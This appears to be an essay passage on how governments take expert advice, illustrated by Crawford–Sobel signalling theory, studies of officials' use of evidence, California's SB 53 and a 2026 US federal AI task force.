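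| Arrangement | Minister's typical error (root mean square) |
|---|---|
| No advice | 29 days |
| Adviser with a bias of 10 days | 18 days |
| Adviser with a bias of 5 days | 13 days |
| Adviser with a bias of 10 days makes the decision | 10 days |

The bottom row follows from a later result by the economist Wouter Dessein. In this standard case, whenever the adviser could tell the minister anything useful, the minister does better by handing over the decision than by asking for advice. The adviser would then use everything she knows, and the decision would be off by only her bias of 10 days. This is a real disadvantage of keeping advice non-binding. But the result assumes that the bias, *b*, stays the same after the adviser gains power, and companies would have much more reason to court an adviser who made the decision.

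A minister learns most from advisers who want roughly what she wants. How much she learns from each answer also depends on which way the adviser leans. The cautious adviser's "short" covers a range of only 30 days, while her "long" covers 70, so the minister learns more from her reassurance than from her warning. If the developer's engineers would prefer 10 days less than the minister, the boundary moves to 70 and "long" becomes their more informative answer, so she should take it seriously when a company tells her to hold back its own model.

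Advisers who share a minister's aims can tell her more, but her opponents have different aims and will believe less of what those advisers say in public. Terry wanted to persuade smokers and legislators, so he needed experts whom the tobacco industry would accept, even if closer allies could have briefed him just as well.

### Reputation, rivals and evidence

Crawford and Sobel's adviser speaks once, alone and without proof. In practice, ministers can do better than this.

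An adviser who expects to be asked again has a reputation to protect, which usually discourages lying but can also discourage honesty. The economist Stephen Morris showed in 2001 that an adviser who shares the minister's aims may withhold a true warning to avoid looking like someone who always warns. A safety researcher who has already raised two false alarms may be tempted to do the same.

Vijay Krishna and John Morgan found, also in 2001, that a decision-maker gains from hearing two experts with opposite biases. If both are biased the same way, she learns no more than she would from the less biased one alone. In theory, then, one safety campaigner and one engineer from the developer would help the minister more than three campaigners would.

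The most important omission for AI is evidence that the minister can check. Suppose developers can withhold test results but cannot forge them. A developer with good results will show them, so the minister should treat silence as a bad sign. The developer with the next-best results then gains by showing them too, and eventually everyone except the worst discloses. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom both described this in 1981. But the argument works only if the minister knows which tests each developer ran, because she won't notice missing results from a test she has never heard of. If the government required developers to register tests before running them, she could more easily tell when results were being withheld.

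People are also more honest than the model assumes. When Hongbin Cai and Joseph Wang had students play a version of the game in 2006, the advisers revealed more, and the decision-makers trusted them more, than the theory predicts. But the students played for small sums, while a developer may have billions of dollars at stake.

### Credible, relevant and fair

A different account of why people act on expert advice comes from case studies. In 2003 David Cash and colleagues examined efforts to use science in environmental management, such as seasonal climate forecasts for farmers and assessments of air pollution that crosses European borders. They concluded that expert information is likely to influence decisions when the people involved see it as credible, relevant and legitimate. Credible means that the evidence and argument are technically adequate, and relevant means that the information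 bears on a decision somebody is facing. Legitimate means that the process was unbiased and treated different values and interests fairly.

Strengthening one quality of advice can weaken another. For example, a panel that waits for more test runs will be more credible but may report after the decision is made.

The account is plausible, but case studies are a weak test of it, because researchers who know that a government followed some advice may find it easy to describe that advice as credible, relevant and fair. Two later studies of government officials provide a better test.

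### Brazilian mayors and American cities

In 2021 Jonas Hjort and colleagues published two experiments with officials from 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. In one, mayors and other officials could give up something of value to learn the results of policy evaluations. Many were willing to, and they changed their beliefs when they saw the findings. They valued studies with larger samples more, as would be expected if they cared about credibility. But they did not value studies from poorer countries more than studies from rich ones, although those from poorer countries might have been more relevant to Brazil.

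The other experiment measured what mayors did. The researchers invited a random selection of mayors to a short session about research on reminder letters, which cheaply increase the number of people who pay their taxes on time. More than a year later, the researchers asked the municipalities whether they were sending such letters. Attending the session had raised the probability that a municipality said yes by 10 percentage points, an increase of about a third over the comparison group's rate.

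This is good evidence that officials sometimes fail to act only because they lack information. But it is close to the easiest possible case, since the letters cost little, brought in money and offended no powerful company. Even so, most mayors who heard the evidence did not change their policy because of it. A minister whose panel advises delaying a popular AI product would face far more resistance.

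American cities had even better reasons to act, but usually didn't. Stefano DellaVigna, Woojin Kim and Elizabeth Linos found that 30 cities adopted the change they had tested after only 27% of the 73 randomised trials they had run with a team of behavioural scientists. The cities had tested changes to their own letters and emails on their own residents, so the evidence was about as credible and relevant as officials could hope for.

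The strength of a trial's result did little to predict which changes a city adopted. The best predictor was whether the change was to a letter the city was already sending. Cities adopted 67% of those changes, but only 12% of the ones that needed a new letter. The researchers' main explanation is inertia. A city can keep sending a letter it has improved, but it has to find staff and money for a new one. The trials were not assigned at random to old or new letters, so some other difference could explain part of the 55-point gap, though probably not all of it.

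The two studies support what Cash and colleagues say about credibility, at least for what officials want to know. Neither study varied the fairness of the process, so the evidence for that part of the account still comes from cases like Terry's committee. The studies also suggest a fourth condition, that somebody must be able to act on the advice within an existing routine. An AI panel's findings are therefore more likely to change something if they are attached to decisions that officials already make. For example, if the minister's department holds a weekly meeting on new models, the panel could have its finding put on the agenda instead of recommending a new procedure.

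### Nixon closes the committee

Eisenhower's committee lasted 15 years. Some of its members publicly criticised Nixon's missile-defence plans, and Garwin then testified against the airliner. In January 1973 Nixon abolished the committee and the post of science adviser, and passed the work to the head of the National Science Foundation.

His official reasons had some merit. He wanted a smaller White House staff, and he argued that government departments had far more scientific expertise than in 1957. But departments have budgets and programmes to defend, which is why Eisenhower had wanted separate advice.

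The committee's advice was no less credible than before, but its members' aims had moved further from the president's, and members had shown that they would take their case to Congress if he ignored them. Crawford and Sobel's model would predict that he learned less from them as their aims diverged, and their willingness to go to Congress made each question he asked them politically riskier. Congress restored a White House science office by statute in 1976.

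### British ministers in the pandemic

British ministers consulted scientists constantly in 2020. The Covid-19 Inquiry, led by the retired judge Heather Hallett, still concluded in its November 2025 report on their decisions that the response was "too little, too late".

Ministers mostly followed the advice they had in early March, when few of their scientists were calling for a lockdown. By 16 March SAGE was advising much stricter measures, and England locked down on 23 March. The Inquiry cites modelling suggesting that locking down a week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England in the first wave. The figure depends on the model's assumptions, but it shows how much harm a week's delay between advice and action can do when a danger doubles every few days.

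In the autumn, ministers had clear advice and did not take it. The Inquiry concluded that tougher restrictions in late September or early October might have shortened the second national lockdown, or even made it unnecessary. Johnson had reasons to hesitate, because a lockdown also harms businesses, schools and people's health, and SAGE's role did not include weighing that harm against infections.

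The Inquiry found that SAGE gave high-quality advice very quickly, but that the government had not told it clearly what the goal was. Scientists had to guess whether ministers wanted to suppress the virus or only to keep hospitals from being overwhelmed. In the model's terms, they could not have known how large *b* was. A minister who asks an AI panel for advice could avoid this problem by stating her threshold or by asking only for *p*.

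Ministers also said repeatedly that they were "following the science". Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer for England, told the Inquiry that he had liked the phrase at first but that it became "a millstone round our necks". The phrase gave ministers political cover and left the public unsure who was making the decisions.

An earlier report by the Inquiry, on Britain's preparations, criticised ministers for hearing too narrow a range of scientific opinion and not challenging it enough. It also found that the advisory groups gave too little room for dissent. Following advice helps only if the advice is good, so ministers need some way to test it first.

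### California's working group and SB 53

The best-documented case of a government acting on advice about frontier AI comes from California. On 29 September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to prevent catastrophic harm, be able to shut their models down and hire outside auditors. He objected that the bill singled out models for their size and cost, regardless of how people used them. The same day, he named Fei-Fei Li of Stanford as one of the academics who would help develop a better approach.

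His motives were probably mixed. The group helped him defend a veto that many AI companies wanted, and it postponed the question for months. But it also had a real task, because he had just rejected the only detailed proposal he had. The group published a draft in March 2025, invited comments, and issued its final report in June.

Senator Scott Wiener, who had written the vetoed bill, had meanwhile introduced SB 53. The early version protected whistleblowers at AI companies and included plans for a public computing cluster. In July, about three weeks after the final report, Wiener added requirements to publish safety information and report incidents, and said he was putting the group's recommendations into law. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after his veto.

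| The group's recommendation | What SB 53 does |
|---|---|
| Make developers disclose their safety practices and tests | The largest developers must publish a safety framework, and all frontier developers must publish a report with each new model |
| Collect reports of serious incidents | Developers must report to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Protect whistleblowers, perhaps beyond direct employees | Protects employees who work on serious safety risks, but not contractors |
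| Encourage outside assessment, with legal protection for researchers | Developers must disclose how far outside evaluators took part; no compulsory audit and no protection for researchers |
| Use thresholds that combine several measures and can change | Covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, with heavier duties above $500 million in yearly revenue; a state department proposes updates each year |

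This is stronger evidence of influence than a simple match between advice and law, because the bill existed before the report and its author changed it soon afterwards in the direction the group had recommended. Whistleblower protection isn't the same kind of evidence, because the bill already included it before the report.

The proposals that became law also required little change from companies. Several leading companies were already publishing safety frameworks, so the duty to publish mostly made an existing practice mandatory, much as the American cities kept improving letters they already sent. A July version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before the final vote. Newsom's group therefore seems to have influenced the law considerably, but within the limits of what companies and the governor would accept.

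### The Super Intelligence Force

The American federal government began its own consultation on 4 October 2026, when President Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, using his preferred name for AI. AI companies had signed his voluntary safety accord five days earlier. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), Clayton leads the force with Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. The force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

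Vice President JD Vance, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Wiles are also members, according to the Wall Street Journal's account in Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*. Wiles will therefore receive a report from a body she sits on. The Force is made up of the people who make the decisions and has none of the independence of an outside adviser. It could still be a useful recipient of technical advice, since an official who reads a finding there can act on it the same day.

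The Force adopted its charter on 15 October, which gave it 120 days to report to Trump, according to Gold (2026) in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. The report should therefore reach him around 12 February 2027. It will cover AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible consequences of excessive regulation, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

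The deadline falls after the November midterm elections, in which AI was a volatile issue. The timing resembles that of Lord Browne's review, but four months is not long for a subject this large, and the summer's accidents gave the White House a reason to want answers. Trump had told a technology conference in mid-September that fears about AI were "all a hoax" (IBTimes UK, *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'*), but within three weeks he set up a body to study them.

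Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* notes that Clayton, a lawyer and former head of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), helped to set up his law firm's cybersecurity practice but is not an AI researcher. The Force sought technical advice at its first meeting by commissioning a report from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology, a distant successor to the committee that Nixon closed. The council will assess cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability".

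Clayton said that David Sacks will lead the risk study, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. Sacks, a venture capitalist and former Trump adviser, reportedly helped to delay the executive order on AI testing. He co-chairs the science council and takes part in the task force as an outsider. Crawford and Sobel's model may explain why Trump would choose him. Trump and Sacks have similar aims, so Trump can believe much of what Sacks tells him. Members of Congress who want stricter rules have less reason to believe Sacks, and the study would persuade more of them if its authors also published their evidence and any dissents.

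The government's own testing centre could supply that evidence, but its leadership is unsettled. Its last director resigned after a few months, and the head of its parent agency is filling in, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Geller (2026) reports in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that CISA, the federal cyber defence agency, is not part of the project. The National Security Agency has its classified benchmarks under Executive Order 14409, and the officials responsible for pre-release testing discussed that work at the Force's November meeting.

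Jay Clayton, Trump's AI czar, makes the administration's case that "the risk of not being first is high", because an adversary that led in AI would create dangers the United States could not control. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that he rejects a pause and says consumer-protection and product-liability laws already cover AI harms. He compares AI with aviation, where the government promoted both the industry and safety. Officials told the Wall Street Journal that risk would still be managed mainly through companies.

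The argument about adversaries deserves weight, and a minister in any country would count something like it in *C*, the cost of holding back a model. The comparison with aviation helps his case less. American airlines must report accidents, regulators certify an aircraft before it carries passengers, and a separate board investigates crashes, but frontier AI has none of these at the federal level.

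Two House Democrats made a related criticism. Lori Trahan said the Force lacked a lasting strategy backed by Congress, and Josh Gottheimer asked whether it would produce real protections or publicity. The charter gives them some support, since it covers how to improve the federal response under existing powers. But it also covers whether the law should require AI companies to report security breaches and hacking incidents.

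Leaders of the Super Intelligence Force initially warned companies that late notification of incidents and a failure to take responsibility would "not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Anthropic agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during tests between May and August, and Clayton cited this as a reason to consider compulsory reporting (MeriTalk, 2026, *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*). Yet the White House account of the first meeting mentions no discussion of new laws or rules (NDTV, *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*).

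The emphasis had changed by 12 November, when members discussed how banks, energy companies and emergency services could report AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences (CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*). An official told Bloomberg that agencies had also heard a request to limit companies' liability for cyber incidents for 12 months (via Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*). A Justice Department task force, announced a week earlier, will coordinate prosecutions involving AI and act as the department's contact with the Force (National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*).

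Offering companies limited liability in exchange for reports makes some sense as a way to get information. A company that expects a lawsuit after every honest report has aims far from the government's, and limiting its liability brings them closer. But it also reduces what companies pay for the accidents they cause. Requiring companies to report, and protecting them only if their reports are prompt and complete, would probably get more information while shielding them less from liability.

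On 3 December officials met six signatories of the accord (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) to set dates. The companies agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes the White House as saying that each company "will aim to" have an independent board committee review its compliance by the January date. The Force can check whether the companies meet these dates before its own report is due. However, the auditors will work for the companies, and the administration has not said how it will monitor their findings.

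The administration had not announced any compulsory reporting by mid-November. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, so they could hold hearings on the Force's report as soon as it appears. They could ask Clayton which of its conclusions came from the science council and which came from the officials who commissioned it.
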